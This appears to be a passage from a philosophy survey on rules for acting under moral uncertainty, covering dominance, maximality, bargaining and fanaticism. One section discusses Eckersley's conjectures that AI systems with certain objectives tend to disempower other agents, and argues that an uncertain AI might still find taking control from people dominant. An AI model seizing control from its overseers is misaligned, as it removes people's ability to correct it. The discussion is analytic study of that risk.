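Dominance gives no verdict if even one theory slightly favours the option that the others rank lower. Suppose a fish farm can adopt a slightly cheaper method of slaughter (X) or keep its present one (Y). T1 counts only human interests, and T2 also counts the suffering of fish. The values on T1 and T2 are (1, −1000) for X and (0, 0) for Y, so neither option dominates.

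Maximality can decide the case with very little more information. If T1 has a weight of w, X has a total of

w·1 + (1 − w)·(−1000) = 1001w − 1000

and Y has a total of 0. X is ahead only if w is greater than 1000/1001, or about 0.99900. Y therefore wins under every weight on T1 from 0.001 to 0.999, although it leads by only 0.001 at the upper end.

A farm that is evenly split between the theories should choose X only if one unit on T1 is worth more than 1,000 units on T2. If the farm were 90% confident in T1, that threshold would fall to about 111. In either case, the farm can be very vague about the exchange rate and still have a clear answer. But someone has to rule out the extreme rates, because the −1000 might only mean that T2 has small units.

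Mogensen defends maximality for an agent whose evidence doesn't fix a single probability function. One of his examples is the effect of saving children from malaria. Studies disagree about whether births then fall by enough to offset the lives saved, and it is unclear whether a larger population would be good for later generations. A precise probability would overstate what anyone knows, so he represents the agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions, all of which her evidence allows.

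If every function in the set gives one option a higher expected value than another, it seems clear that she should prefer the first. Maximality adds that she should prefer it only then. Mogensen points out that any other rule which derives her choices from pairwise preferences of this kind would sometimes make her prefer an option even though its expected value isn't higher on every probability function she accepts. One such rule ranks options by their lowest expected value. It would require the charity to choose the mixed project, which has the highest guaranteed total. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. Maximality lets a cautious charity choose the mixed project and a bolder one choose the clinic.

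He concludes that every rival to maximality has its own drawbacks and none is better all things considered, so nobody can rule maximality out. He doesn't claim to have proved that it is correct.

Mogensen's argument concerns uncertainty about facts. MacAskill and colleagues provide part of what is needed to extend it to moral theories. They hold that people should treat moral and empirical uncertainty in the same way, even when their credences are imprecise. If maximality is right for imprecise beliefs about malaria, then on their view it is also right for imprecise beliefs about morality. But this extends the argument only to imprecise credences. Mogensen's agent has a single measure of value, so his argument doesn't show what to do when the exchange rate between moral theories is vague.

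### Weighing without a complete ranking

Riedener deals with exchange rates by working backwards. He doesn't assume that the theories' values are comparable and then derive a ranking. He starts with a ranking and proves what numbers must lie behind it. The ranking covers prospects, which are lotteries over pairs of a theory and an outcome (for example, a 30% chance that T1 is true and the clinic gets built). It places one prospect above another if it is better in light of the uncertainty about which theory is true. Earlier arguments of this type had assumed that the ranking covers every pair. Riedener drops this assumption and keeps the following:

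- If a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c.
- Mixing two prospects with the same chance of the same third prospect doesn't change which is better.
- If a ranking holds at every step of two converging sequences of prospects, it also holds at their limits.
- Some pair of a theory and an outcome is at least as good as every other pair, some pair is at least as bad as every other, and the best is better than the worst.
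- If every theory with positive probability ranks a at least as high as b, and one ranks it higher, then a is better.

The last assumption is dominance again. (Riedener's version has a further clause, which keeps the numbers from making a theory more definite than it is.) He also assumes that each theory's own ranking satisfies the first three conditions. From all this he proves that there is a set U of functions such that, for any prospects a and b,

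a is at least as good as b if and only if Σ a(i,x)·u(i,x) ≥ Σ b(i,x)·u(i,x) for every u in U.

Here a(i,x) is the probability, under prospect a, that theory i is true and outcome x occurs, and u(i,x) is the value of x on theory i, on a scale common to all the theories. Each function in U therefore includes a full set of exchange rates, which can differ from one function to another. The theorem also gives meaning to rough comparisons. A difference on T1 is at least twice as large as a difference on T2 if it is at least twice as large on every function in U. The charity made such a comparison when it ruled out either difference being more than 7/3 times the other.

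This ranking has the same form as the one behind maximality, except in how it treats ties. For Riedener, a is better than b if a's total is never lower than b's and is higher on at least one function in U, which is close to Walley's version of the rule. Adding a completeness assumption would reduce U to a single function and restore the ordinary formula.

An agent can satisfy every condition on the list and still leave some options unranked, so gaps in her ranking don't show that she hasn't finished weighing her theories. The theorem also applies when a theory itself leaves some options unranked, as Riedener thinks many do. On a pluralist view that includes rights, special obligations and impersonal goodness, there may be no determinate facts about how these weigh against one another.

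The theorem's third assumption rules out theories that take absolute priority over others, and the fourth rules out theories that can't be compared at all. Riedener considers both kinds extreme and implausible, but a sceptic who thinks that no two theories can ever be compared will reject the fourth assumption. His second theorem, which recovers the agent's credences from her judgements, requires those credences to be exact, and he calls the assumption that secures this "undoubtedly very strong". So his results allow vague exchange rates with exact credences, while Mogensen's argument covers vague credences with a single measure of value. Neither argument quite covers vague exchange rates and vague credences together, which maximality is meant to handle. Riedener's theorems are also about theories of what is good, and he warns that many theories of what people ought to do seem to violate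 the first assumption.

### Eckersley's uncertainty theorems

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues from population ethics that some AI systems should not have a complete ranking of outcomes. He means systems that affect who lives and how well, such as those that allocate medical resources or control weapons. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unattractive implications. One is that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Another is that adding a few tortured people can be better than adding many people with lives worth living.

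A simpler theorem of Arrhenius's uses four conditions, which four populations can illustrate. The totals are in millions.

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 million people at 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q | The same million at 101, plus 199 million at 1 | 300 | 1.5 |
| R | 200 million people at 2 | 400 | 2 |
| S | 200 million people at 3 | 600 | 3 |

The first condition is that some very happy population is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low positive welfare. If P is such a population, it is at least as good as S. The second is that if two populations are the same size and everyone within each has the same welfare, the one with higher welfare is better, so S is better than R. The third is that a population with equal welfare can be at least as good as an unequal one of the same size in which a few people do very well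 and enough others do slightly worse. If 199 million others are enough, R is at least as good as Q. The fourth is that raising everyone's welfare and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make things worse, so Q is at least as good as P. Together, these comparisons imply that P is better than itself.

Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build a system that drops one of the conditions, because there is no consensus on which one to give up. Training the system on human feedback doesn't avoid the choice if the result is still a complete ranking. He proposes making the objective uncertain and describes two ways to do this.

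The first is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Eckersley proves that a partial order must leave at least two comparisons in such a cycle open. If only the comparison of P with S were open, the other three would settle it by making S better than P. Two can be enough, as when an agent is unsure between total and average utilitarianism. Both theories rank S above R and R above Q, but P is worst on the total view and best on the average view. If the agent accepts only what both theories support, she leaves open exactly two of the cycle's comparisons, P with S and Q with P, and violates none of the four conditions outright. The dominance rule then excludes Q and R and keeps P and S.

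Uncertainty alone does not produce this result. If the same agent fixed an exchange rate and maximised expected choiceworthiness, she would again have a complete ranking, which would have to violate one of the conditions.

Eckersley's second proposal is a probability distribution over complete rankings. Any complete ranking violates at least one of the n comparisons in a cycle, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. For the four populations, this means at least one condition has a 25% chance or more of being violated. An agent evenly split between the total and average views has a 50% chance of violating the first condition and a 50% chance of violating the fourth. The proposal gives the system more guidance than a partial order, which doesn't settle the choice between P and S, but it requires exact probabilities, which are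 often as contestable as the exchange rates it avoids.

Eckersley ends with two conjectures about powerful AI systems. The "totalitarian convergence conjecture" is that agents with certain, open-ended objectives on which more is always better will try to disable or disempower other agents in almost all cases. The "pluralistic non-convergence conjecture" is that agents with uncertain objectives won't do so unless the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture, but supports them by observing that people who are unsure what is right tend to tolerate others, and that totalitarian movements have often rested on moral certainty. It is unclear whether later researchers have developed his theorems or tested the conjectures.

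The second conjecture seems doubtful given how dominance works. Researchers worry that AI systems will seek power, since control over resources helps with almost any goal. For a system with ten candidate objectives, taking control from people might do better on all ten than leaving them in charge, in which case dominance excludes leaving them in charge. Uncertainty protects people here only if at least one of the ten objectives gives enough weight to their keeping control.

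## The case for a rule that ranks every option

A minimal rule may leave an agent with several options, and she still has to choose one. Defenders of complete rules think it is worth accepting some extra premises, even disputed ones, to get guidance on that choice. Their argument starts from choices in which only the facts are uncertain, where hardly anyone is content just to avoid options that are worse in every case.

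MacAskill and Ord describe a doctor whose patient, Greg, has either condition A or condition C, with equal probability. Drug A cures condition A completely but kills a patient with condition C, and drug C does the reverse. Drug B almost cures Greg whichever condition he has. None of the drugs dominates another, so the dominance rule would let the doctor prescribe drug A and take a 50% chance of killing him. She could truthfully say that no other drug was sure to do better, but nobody would accept this as an excuse.

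Maximality handles the case better than dominance does. If death is worth 0, a full cure 100 and an almost complete cure 95, drug B has a higher expected value than drug A unless condition A is more than 95% likely, and a higher one than drug C unless condition A is less than 5% likely. Maximality would therefore require even a doctor with only a vague idea of the probabilities to prescribe drug B. The example shows that dominance alone is too weak, but a defender of complete rules needs other cases against maximality.

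### Treating moral and empirical uncertainty alike

MacAskill and Ord argue that the standard rule for empirical uncertainty should also be the default for moral uncertainty. People use the same decision rule whether they are unsure about biology, history or the weather, so it would be arbitrary to make an exception for morality.

One possible reason to make an exception for moral uncertainty is that moral truths, if there are any, are necessary. They couldn't have been false, whereas a coin could have landed the other way. MacAskill and Ord reply with a bet that pays $10 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. That digit couldn't have been different either, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 and should be willing to pay up to $1 for the bet.

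In another of MacAskill and Ord's examples, a diner is certain that she shouldn't eat any animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is an empirical question, or about which capacities make something a person, which is a moral one. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, it could be very important for her to find out which kind she had before ordering, and they think this would be bizarre.

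These examples make a good case for treating credences in moral claims like other credences. But in both, the stakes are already on a common scale. The bet pays in dollars, and eating a person would be the same wrong whichever question the diner is unsure about. Neither example shows how to compare stakes across theories that have no common scale.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, treat the dispute over exchange rates as perhaps the most important difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. They also think someone torn between moral theories should look for a good compromise instead of a good gamble. Since MacAskill and Ord apply their rule only to theories that can be compared, the objection about exchange rates limits how often the analogy helps but doesn't refute it.

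### Unequal stakes

A second argument for complete rules is that they take account of how much is at stake according to each theory. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, compares drivers who wear seat belts although they expect to arrive safely with someone who thinks that eating meat is probably acceptable but might be a severe wrong. A slightly tastier meal doesn't seem worth the risk of committing such a wrong.

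MacAskill and Ord describe a policy that would seriously harm many people in order to prevent slightly greater harm to another group. The agent has 51% credence in a theory on which doing harm is no worse than allowing it, so that rejecting the policy would be slightly wrong. She has 49% credence in a theory on which doing harm is much worse, so that carrying out the policy would be gravely wrong. They think it would be reckless to carry it out just because the first theory is slightly more probable.

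This problem affects the dominance rule, which permits either choice, but not maximality. Rejecting the policy has the higher weighted total whenever the grave wrong is more than 51/49 (about 1.04) times as bad as the slight one. Anyone who calls one wrong grave and the other slight has presumably ruled out a smaller ratio.

The rules give different verdicts if the agent's credence in the second theory is lower. If it is 10%, rejecting the policy has the higher expected value only if the grave wrong is more than nine times as bad as the slight one. If she thinks the ratio could be anything from 5 to 50, maximality permits both choices. This is because going ahead does better at ratios between 5 and 9, even though they make up a small part of the range. Most people would probably still refuse to harm the first group, and would not regard going ahead as equally reasonable.

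A defender of maximality can reply that someone who firmly rejects the policy doesn't take ratios below 9 seriously, so she should remove them from the range. Maximality will then rule out the policy too. This seems right for some agents, since judgements about cases are among the few sources of evidence about exchange rates. But then the rule doesn't help her in these cases, because she has to know the answer before she can set the range.

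Another explanation of her firmness is that she averages over the possible ratios. If 5, 20 and 50 seem equally likely, their average is 25, which is well above 9. Averaging seems appealing because it gives a complete ranking without requiring her to know the exchange rate, but the result can depend on which theory's units she uses.

Suppose the charity is evenly split between its theories and thinks that one unit on T1 is equally likely to be worth half a unit or two units on T2. The average is 1.25, so in T2's units the clinic has an expected value of ½·10·1.25 = 6.25 and the wetland has 5. But one unit on T2 is then equally likely to be worth two units or half a unit on T1, which also averages 1.25, so in T1's units the wetland has 6.25 and the clinic has 5. The charity would have to decide which theory's units to hold fixed, and that choice is as contestable as the exchange rate.

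### Is the rule still complete when its inputs are vague?

MacAskill and Ord allow for a modified version of their view with imprecise credences. If Mogensen is right to accept maximality for imprecise credences about facts, that version could be maximality. An agent could keep a complete ranking by using the midpoint of each range or by comparing the options' worst totals, but either method needs a further premise.

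MacAskill and colleagues suggest a rule very close to maximality for theories with gaps in their rankings, such as a theory on which becoming an excellent clarinettist and becoming an excellent philosopher are incomparable. They propose considering every way of filling the gaps that is consistent with the theory's existing rankings. One option then ranks above another only if its expected choiceworthiness is higher however the gaps are filled in these ways. Some pairs remain unranked, which they call "a result that we can live with".

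MacAskill and Ord's only attempt to estimate an exchange rate from intuitions also ends in a range. They estimate that doing as much good as saving a child's life costs about $3,400, and ask how much is at stake if Peter Singer is right that affluent people must give. Common sense implies that letting a child drown to save $3,400 would be wrong. They think this remains true if the money would buy only a one in ten chance of preventing the death, but they are much less sure about one in a hundred. So the stakes if Singer is right are at least 10 times, and perhaps less than 100 times, what they are if he is wrong and the donor has reason to spend the money on herself.

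MacAskill and Ord conclude that someone with a credence of at least 10% in Singer's view should give, and that someone below 1% may keep the money. Someone at 5% should give if the ratio is above 19 and keep the money if it is below, but the estimate doesn't settle which applies. Maximality would give the same verdicts for ratios from 10 to 100. They call the calculation very rough, and more work might narrow the range. Until then, the formula ranks every option in principle but doesn't determine what the donor at 5% should do.

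### Bargaining between theories

Kaczmarek and colleagues try to reach verdicts without any exchange rate. They start with a donor who has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If the two theories share a scale, a dollar for deworming has an expected value of 0.6·5 + 0.4·1 = 3.4, and a dollar for soup kitchens has 2.6. Maximising expected choiceworthiness therefore means giving all the money to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split it 60 to 40, as some large donors already do when they are unsure what matters most.

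In their model, each theory has a representative who owns a share of the money equal to the donor's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares separately or make deals. Here neither has anything to offer the other, so the money is split 60 to 40.

Deals between representatives matter when separate spending would be wasteful. Suppose a donor is evenly split between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong. If each theory's representative spent half the money, one would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both would rather fund bed nets than split the money this way. If, on each theory, spending the whole sum on its favourite option is worth 10, on the other theory's favourite −10 and on bed nets 3, then separate spending is worth 0 on both theories and bed nets are worth 3.

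To choose among possible deals, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a solution that John Nash proposed in 1950. It picks the option a that maximises

(CW₁(a) − CW₁(d)) · (CW₂(a) − CW₂(d))

where d is the disagreement point, meaning what happens if the representatives make no deal. Bed nets win here with a product of 9. Multiplying one theory's numbers by ten would multiply every product by ten, so it wouldn't change which option wins. This is why the method needs no exchange rate, and why a theory can't gain influence just by having larger numbers.

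Nash proved that his bargaining solution is the only one that satisfies four conditions. Rescaling a bargainer's numbers doesn't change the outcome. No feasible alternative is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the other. Bargainers in identical positions do equally well. Removing an option that wouldn't have been chosen doesn't change the choice. An agent who uses this method has to accept all four conditions. The agent also has to accept measurable differences in value between options within each theory, credences exact enough to fix the shares, and a particular disagreement point.

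The disagreement point is hard to specify when there is nothing to divide. Suppose an agent has 10% credence in a theory on which she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers, and 90% credence in a theory that forbids it. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals her credence in it. She would then have a 10% chance of having to push the man. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is for her to do whatever the lottery would most probably select, which is not to push him.

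Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt raise a further problem about what counts as one choice. Their agent must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory, which gives much more weight to where the money goes, and a common-sense theory, which gives much more weight to whether she kills. If she treats this as one choice among four combinations, Nash's solution is to let the two die and fund the work on extinction. If she treats it as two separate choices, bargaining gives a 50–50 lottery each time, and any of the four combinations could be permissible. Kaczmarek and colleagues reasonably reply that an agent's options are the plans she can decide on now, here the four combinations, but this adds another premise to the argument.

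The bargaining approach of Kaczmarek and colleagues also conflicts with dominance. Suppose George can save a child's life or buy his dream car. Common-sense morality permits both, but he has some credence in Singer's view that he must save the child. The representative of common sense is indifferent between the options, so Kaczmarek and colleagues let George spend the share of his money allotted to common sense on the car. They count this freedom as an advantage. But if common sense is indifferent, giving all the money is just as good on that theory and better on Singer's. Bargaining therefore permits a choice that even the dominance rule excludes, which seems to violate Nash's second condition.

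### When one unlikely theory decides everything

The most common objection to maximising expected choiceworthiness is that a theory with high enough stakes can settle a choice even if the agent is almost certain that the theory is false. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. The right room contains one collapsed person, and the left room has a 50% chance of containing four people.

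| Option | Utilitarian theory (0.99) | Deontological theory (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it has 99% credence in the theory that favours going left. It would go left only if its credence in the deontological theory fell below 1 in 9,001. Szabo and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For any theories and options an agent starts with, and any credence, however small, there are further theories that would determine the whole ranking with no more than that credence in total.

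Defenders can reply that this problem comes with taking stakes into account at all. Makins describes the two as "two sides of the same coin". The alternatives that Szabo and colleagues propose support him. One discards the most extreme evaluations of each option before averaging, which stops a theory from dominating if its credence is small enough to fall within the discarded share. Another ranks options by their median evaluation, which stops unlikely theories from dominating altogether. But the median follows any theory with a credence above 50%, however high the stakes are according to the others. In the case of the harmful policy, an agent using the median would go ahead on the basis of a 51% credence.

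Infinite stakes create a worse problem for the formula. MacAskill and Ord imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The formula then forbids the lie, and would do so for any credence in the absolutist theory above zero. But Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong. The sum for lying then includes both positive and negative infinity, so it is undefined.

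MacAskill and Ord's main reply is that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts. Nobody should completely rule out an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers, and decision theorists have no fully satisfactory way to handle that possibility. Whatever solves the problem for facts should also solve it for morality. This is a good defence of the analogy, but it doesn't help someone who has to adopt a rule now.

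MacAskill and Ord also suggest treating absolutism as a theory that only ranks options. Doug could then use Borda scoring, which favours the lie. Alternatively, he could compare the theories by assuming that they agree about how bad a lie is, rather than about the value of a life. On utilitarianism, saving the ten is worth about 100 times as much as avoiding the lie, so lying has a net value of 99 on this scale. On absolutism, its value is −1. MacAskill and Ord find this comparison less natural, but think Doug should give it some credence. If that credence is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism, or about 0.01%, he should lie.

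The last reply gives the intuitive answer, but only by letting an even less likely hypothesis determine whether ten people live. This is a strange way to reach that answer, and it does little to reassure anyone worried that hypotheses with tiny credences will dominate decisions.

Makins thinks the numbers should come from the agent's desires, not from the moral theories. The agent asks how strongly she would want each option if a given theory were true, and averages those desires. An unlikely theory can then outweigh the others only if she would care enough about its verdicts. Her desires also provide a common scale for theories that lack one. But an agent who cares little about morality can give every demanding theory a small weight, and Makins doesn't count this as irrational. The proposal is also difficult to apply to a hospital's protocol, since the people affected by the protocol would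 want different things.

Minimal rules avoid domination, but an unlikely theory can still prevent them from ranking one option above another. The dominance rule permits Doug to let the ten people die because absolutism favours it. Maximality does too, if both ways of comparing the theories are admissible. MacAskill and colleagues found the same problem in their proposal for theories with gaps. Suppose an agent is 99.99% confident in utilitarianism and gives the rest of her credence to a theory on which there is no fact about how one person's welfare compares with another's. One way of filling the second theory's gaps makes preventing a stranger's headache a trillion times as valuable as saving a hundred other people. The proposal therefore doesn't rank saving the hundred above preventing the headache. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this result by giving both theories' values the same variance,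 which rules out such extreme comparisons but relies on a contested method.

### Is silence a failure?

Kaczmarek and colleagues hold that the purpose of a theory of moral uncertainty is to recommend a concrete plan of action. If so, a rule that permits Doug to choose either option fails, however few premises it uses. Defenders of minimal rules can answer that a recommendation is useful only if there is some reason to trust it. They can also give the agent a second rule for choosing among the options the first rule permits, without claiming that the second rule identifies the better option.

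Which side is right depends partly on whether there is a fact about the exchange rate. If there is, an agent who is unsure of it is like an insurer who thinks the chance of a flood is between 1% and 3%. The insurer still has to set a premium, and even a rough estimate is better than treating every figure in the range as equally good. If there is no such fact, as Riedener suggests, the agent has nothing to estimate, and a rule that leaves some options unranked is accurate.

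## What the dominance rule still assumes

If the dominance rule leaves some options unranked because any ranking would be made up, it should not depend on made-up premises itself. It needs few inputs, but it still assumes that the theories rank the options, that an agent who doubts the rule should still follow it, that she can leave some theories off her list, and that each theory has its own way of dealing with uncertain facts. Philosophers have challenged all four assumptions, and the challenge to the third is probably the hardest to answer.

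### Theories that leave options unranked

Suppose a town can build a library (O), a theatre (P) or a park (Q). It divides its credence among three theories about the value of knowledge, beauty and nature, and each theory ranks only one pair of these options.

| Theory | Ranking | Incomparable with both |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Library above theatre | Park |
| T2 | Theatre above park | Library |
| T3 | Park above library | Theatre |

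MacAskill's *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) uses theories with this structure against a natural way of stating the dominance rule. This principle, which Tarsney calls Dominance over Theories, requires an agent to choose X over Y if at least one theory in which she has credence favours X and none favours Y.

T1 favours the library over the theatre, and T2 and T3 treat those two as incomparable, so the principle implies that the town should choose the library over the theatre. Only T2 ranks the theatre against the park, and it favours the theatre, so the town should choose the theatre over the park. Only T3 ranks the park against the library, and it favours the park, so the town should choose the park over the library. These preferences form a cycle, so whatever the town builds, the principle implies that it should have built something else. If the town used the principle to exclude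 options, it would exclude all three.

The principle sounds harmless because people usually have in mind theories that rank every pair of options. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) describes Jane's risotto as more choiceworthy than the foie gras on some views she finds plausible and less choiceworthy on none. He assumes in that part of the thesis that theories rank every pair, so a theory that favours neither dish must rank them equally. If theories can leave some pairs unranked, a theory that favours neither dish might not compare them.

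MacAskill's replacement is Genuine Dominance over Theories. An agent should choose X over Y if some theory favours X and every other theory in which she has credence ranks the two as equal. This rule excludes none of the town's three options, because for each pair of buildings, on two of the theories the buildings are incomparable, not equal.

The replacement principle, which is the dominance rule in different words, can't produce a cycle in any other case either. Suppose it ranked O above P, P above Q, and Q above O. Every theory would then rank O at least as high as P, P at least as high as Q, and Q at least as high as O, which is possible only if every theory ranks all three equally. But then no theory would rank O above P, so the principle wouldn't either.

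The drawback is that one theory with a gap can prevent the rule from excluding an option, however low the agent's credence in that theory. How often this happens depends on the kind of gap. MacAskill and colleagues call incomparability mild if some trade-offs between the two values are possible. For instance, becoming an outstanding clarinettist may still be better than becoming a mediocre philosopher. The dominance rule can still exclude options in many cases when incomparability is mild, because these theories still rank many pairs of options.

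One radical view of incomparability holds that nobody's welfare can be compared with anyone else's, so an option is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for no one. If the charity choosing between two contractors for the same mixed project has even a tiny credence in this view, it can no longer exclude the less efficient contractor, the only option that dominance had removed. Hiring the more efficient firm helps the patients but is worse for the other firm's owner, so the two options are incomparable on the radical view.

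MacAskill and colleagues think that radical views are implausible but deserve some credence, and they limit the influence of these views by equalising variances. The dominance rule can't do this, because a ranking of options has no variance. Someone who relies on dominance alone has to exclude radical views or accept that they will block most of the rule's verdicts.

### Setting nihilism aside

MacAskill was responding to a 2006 argument by Jacob Ross that an agent may ignore moral nihilism when deciding what to do. According to nihilism, nothing is good or bad, or right or wrong. This means that no option is better than any other, and also that no two options are equally good.

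Tarsney recounts Ross's example, in which Ross must send a runaway trolley left or right. Ross has a credence of 0.01 in an ordinary moral theory that favours the left and 0.99 in nihilism. The small credence gives him some reason to send the trolley left. Only a reason to send it right could outweigh this, and nihilism provides no reasons either way. So he should send it left, and the same argument would work if his credence in the ordinary theory were one in a million.

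The argument is easy to accept for a view close to nihilism, on which all options are equally choiceworthy, since even MacAskill's stricter principle, Genuine Dominance, then applies. But Ross's nihilist denies that the options are equal, so Genuine Dominance does not favour sending the trolley left. MacAskill concluded that dominance can't justify ignoring nihilism, because the only version that would do so leads to cycles.

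Tarsney's solution is a strengthened principle that replaces MacAskill's notion of equality with a definition from John Broome. On Broome's definition, two things are equally good if neither is better than the other and they are better than, and worse than, exactly the same other things. If nihilism is true, nothing is better than anything, so left and right satisfy the definition trivially. The library and the park do not satisfy it on T1, because the library is better than the theatre and the park isn't.

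| Principle | What a theory that doesn't favour X must imply | Excluded in the town's case | Can set nihilism aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance over Theories | Y is not better than X | All three options | Yes |
| Genuine Dominance over Theories | X and Y are equally good | None | No |
| Strengthened Genuine Dominance | Neither is better, and both stand in the same relations to everything else | None | Yes |

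The strengthened principle works only if "everything else" includes options that aren't available. If the town could build only the library or the park, the two would count as equal, because T1 ranks neither above the other and there is no third option to tell them apart. But T1 presumably ranks a slightly larger library above the planned one and not above the park, which shows that the library and the park are incomparable rather than equal. So to use the principle, an agent has to know how her theories rank some unavailable options.

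Tarsney's repair restores Ross's argument, but it doesn't help with theories that really leave options incomparable. Those theories rank many things, so two options they leave unranked usually won't meet Broome's definition. The dominance rule still gives no verdict on such pairs, as it gave none to the donor who thought a gift and a television might be incomparable.

### Following a rule that is probably false

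Tarsney finds a different objection to Ross more worrying. It comes from a version of nihilism, named after the ancient atomist Democritus, on which only fundamental physical things exist. On this view, no claim about what anyone should do is true, because reasons, duties and values are not fundamental physical things. Tarsney's credence in the view is less than half, but he thinks it more reasonable than many popular moral views, and he suspects that a significant number of philosophers accept something like it.

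The dominance principle is a claim about what people should do, so it is false if the Democritean view is true. An agent's credence in the principle therefore can't be higher than 1 minus her credence in that view. If all of Ross's 0.99 credence in nihilism went to the Democritean version, his credence in the dominance principle could be at most 0.01. It is hard to see why he would have to act on a principle that he reasonably considers at least 99% likely to be false.

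Less sweeping forms of nihilism avoid this problem. Someone who thinks there are no moral facts may still think there are facts about what it is rational to do given one's beliefs. If dominance is a norm of rationality, her nihilism gives her no reason to reject it.

An obvious response for an agent who does doubt the principle is to look for a further rule. If she is unsure whether to follow the dominance rule or simply her favourite theory, she could use a second-level rule to choose between them. But she will probably be a little unsure about that rule too, and will need a third-level rule, and so on. Weatherson, whose argument Tarsney sets out, thinks that this regress never ends. If a norm applies to someone only to the extent that she believes it, and she has some doubt about every norm, she would have to consider infinitely many rules before she could make any rational decision.

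The regress stops if at least one norm applies to people whatever they believe about it. Tarsney's candidate is the requirement to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Dominance follows from that requirement, so an agent would be rationally required to obey dominance even if she had good grounds for thinking it false. This defence won't appeal to people who adopted dominance to avoid that requirement. They can propose instead that dominance itself applies whatever people believe about it, which assumes less. Tarsney does not claim to have settled whether any norm has this status.

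Weatherson would stop the regress somewhere else. If some norms apply even to people who don't believe them, ordinary moral norms could too, and then an agent's moral doubts would make no difference to what she ought to do. A defender of dominance therefore needs to explain why a norm about uncertainty applies to people who don't believe it but a norm against lying doesn't. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) derives the requirements of rationality from an agent's beliefs about the value of her options. On this account, a norm that connects those beliefs to choices is part of rationality, and a norm against lying isn't. Someone who doubts the connecting norm can still be irrational when she violates it, much as someone who doubts a law of logic can still contradict herself.

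Many philosophers would reject this account of rationality. But maximising expected choiceworthiness needs a similar defence, because an agent can doubt that rule too. The regress is therefore a reason to worry about all rules for moral uncertainty, not a reason to prefer a complete one.

Doubt about which rule is right may even be less of a problem for dominance. Several other rules give the same verdict on Jane's risotto, so she doesn't need a further rule to choose between them if she is unsure which is right. There are exceptions to this agreement, such as bargaining, but the complete rules conflict far more often when no option dominates.

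### Which theories count

An option is dominated only if a rival is at least as good on every theory in which the agent has credence. In "Can Dominance Reasoning Stand on Its Own?", a section of his dissertation, Tarsney argues that this condition is never strictly satisfied. He is sympathetic to regularity, the requirement that only logical truths should have a credence of 1 and only logical falsehoods a credence of 0. Regularity implies that people should have some minute credence even in the claim that torturing babies for fun is always obligatory. So for any two options, an agent who satisfies regularity will have some credence in a theory on which the seemingly worse option is better. Jane, for instance, must have some credence in a theory on which plants matter and geese don't.

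Tarsney accepts with regret that nobody can be strictly certain that one option is at least as good as another. Many people would reply that some moral claims are certain. It seems certain, for example, that refraining from torturing a baby for fun is at least as good as doing it. Tarsney answers that this claim is not a truth of logic, and that even if it is true because of the concepts involved, people can be wrong about concepts.

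He concludes that dominance arguments are useful only because they approximate some fuller rule, such as maximising expected choiceworthiness. If X is very unlikely to be better than Y, almost any sensible rule will favour Y. An agent can then use dominance to identify conclusions she can be confident in before she has decided which fuller rule is correct.

Jane's dinner shows what the approximation requires. Suppose she has a credence of 0.7 in a theory on which the two dishes tie, 0.2999 in a theory on which the risotto is better by 10, and 0.0001 in the theory about plants, on which the foie gras is better by s. If all three theories share a scale, the risotto's lead in expected choiceworthiness is

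0.2999·10 − 0.0001·s

which is positive as long as s is below 29,990. Jane can safely ignore the theory about plants if it has less than about 3,000 times as much at stake as the theory about geese.

Hardly anyone would object to that limit, but it is an intertheoretic comparison, which the dominance rule was supposed to avoid. If Tarsney is right that dominance is only an approximation, people who use it rely on rough exchange rates without stating them. Jane might do better to use maximality, which would rule out the foie gras for any range of exchange rates within the limit and would require her to state the limit.

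Views less far-fetched than the theories about plants and torture can also block dominance. In *Never Just Save the Few*, Sung discusses a case from the philosopher John Taurek in which a supply of a drug could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Taurek and several other philosophers, including Elizabeth Anscombe and Kieran Setiya, hold that saving either the one or the five is permissible. Sung replies that even someone who is almost sure this view is right should save the five, because doing so is no worse than saving the one if the view is right, and better if it is wrong.

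The argument is valid as long as these are the only two views. But some philosophers think each person should have a chance of rescue. The rescuer might toss a coin, or hold a weighted lottery that gives the five a better chance than the one. On these views, saving the five outright is wrong.

| Option | Saving either group is permissible | One must save the greater number | One must hold a lottery |
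|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five outright | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong |
| Save the one outright | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Hold a lottery | Permissible | Risks a wrong | Permissible |

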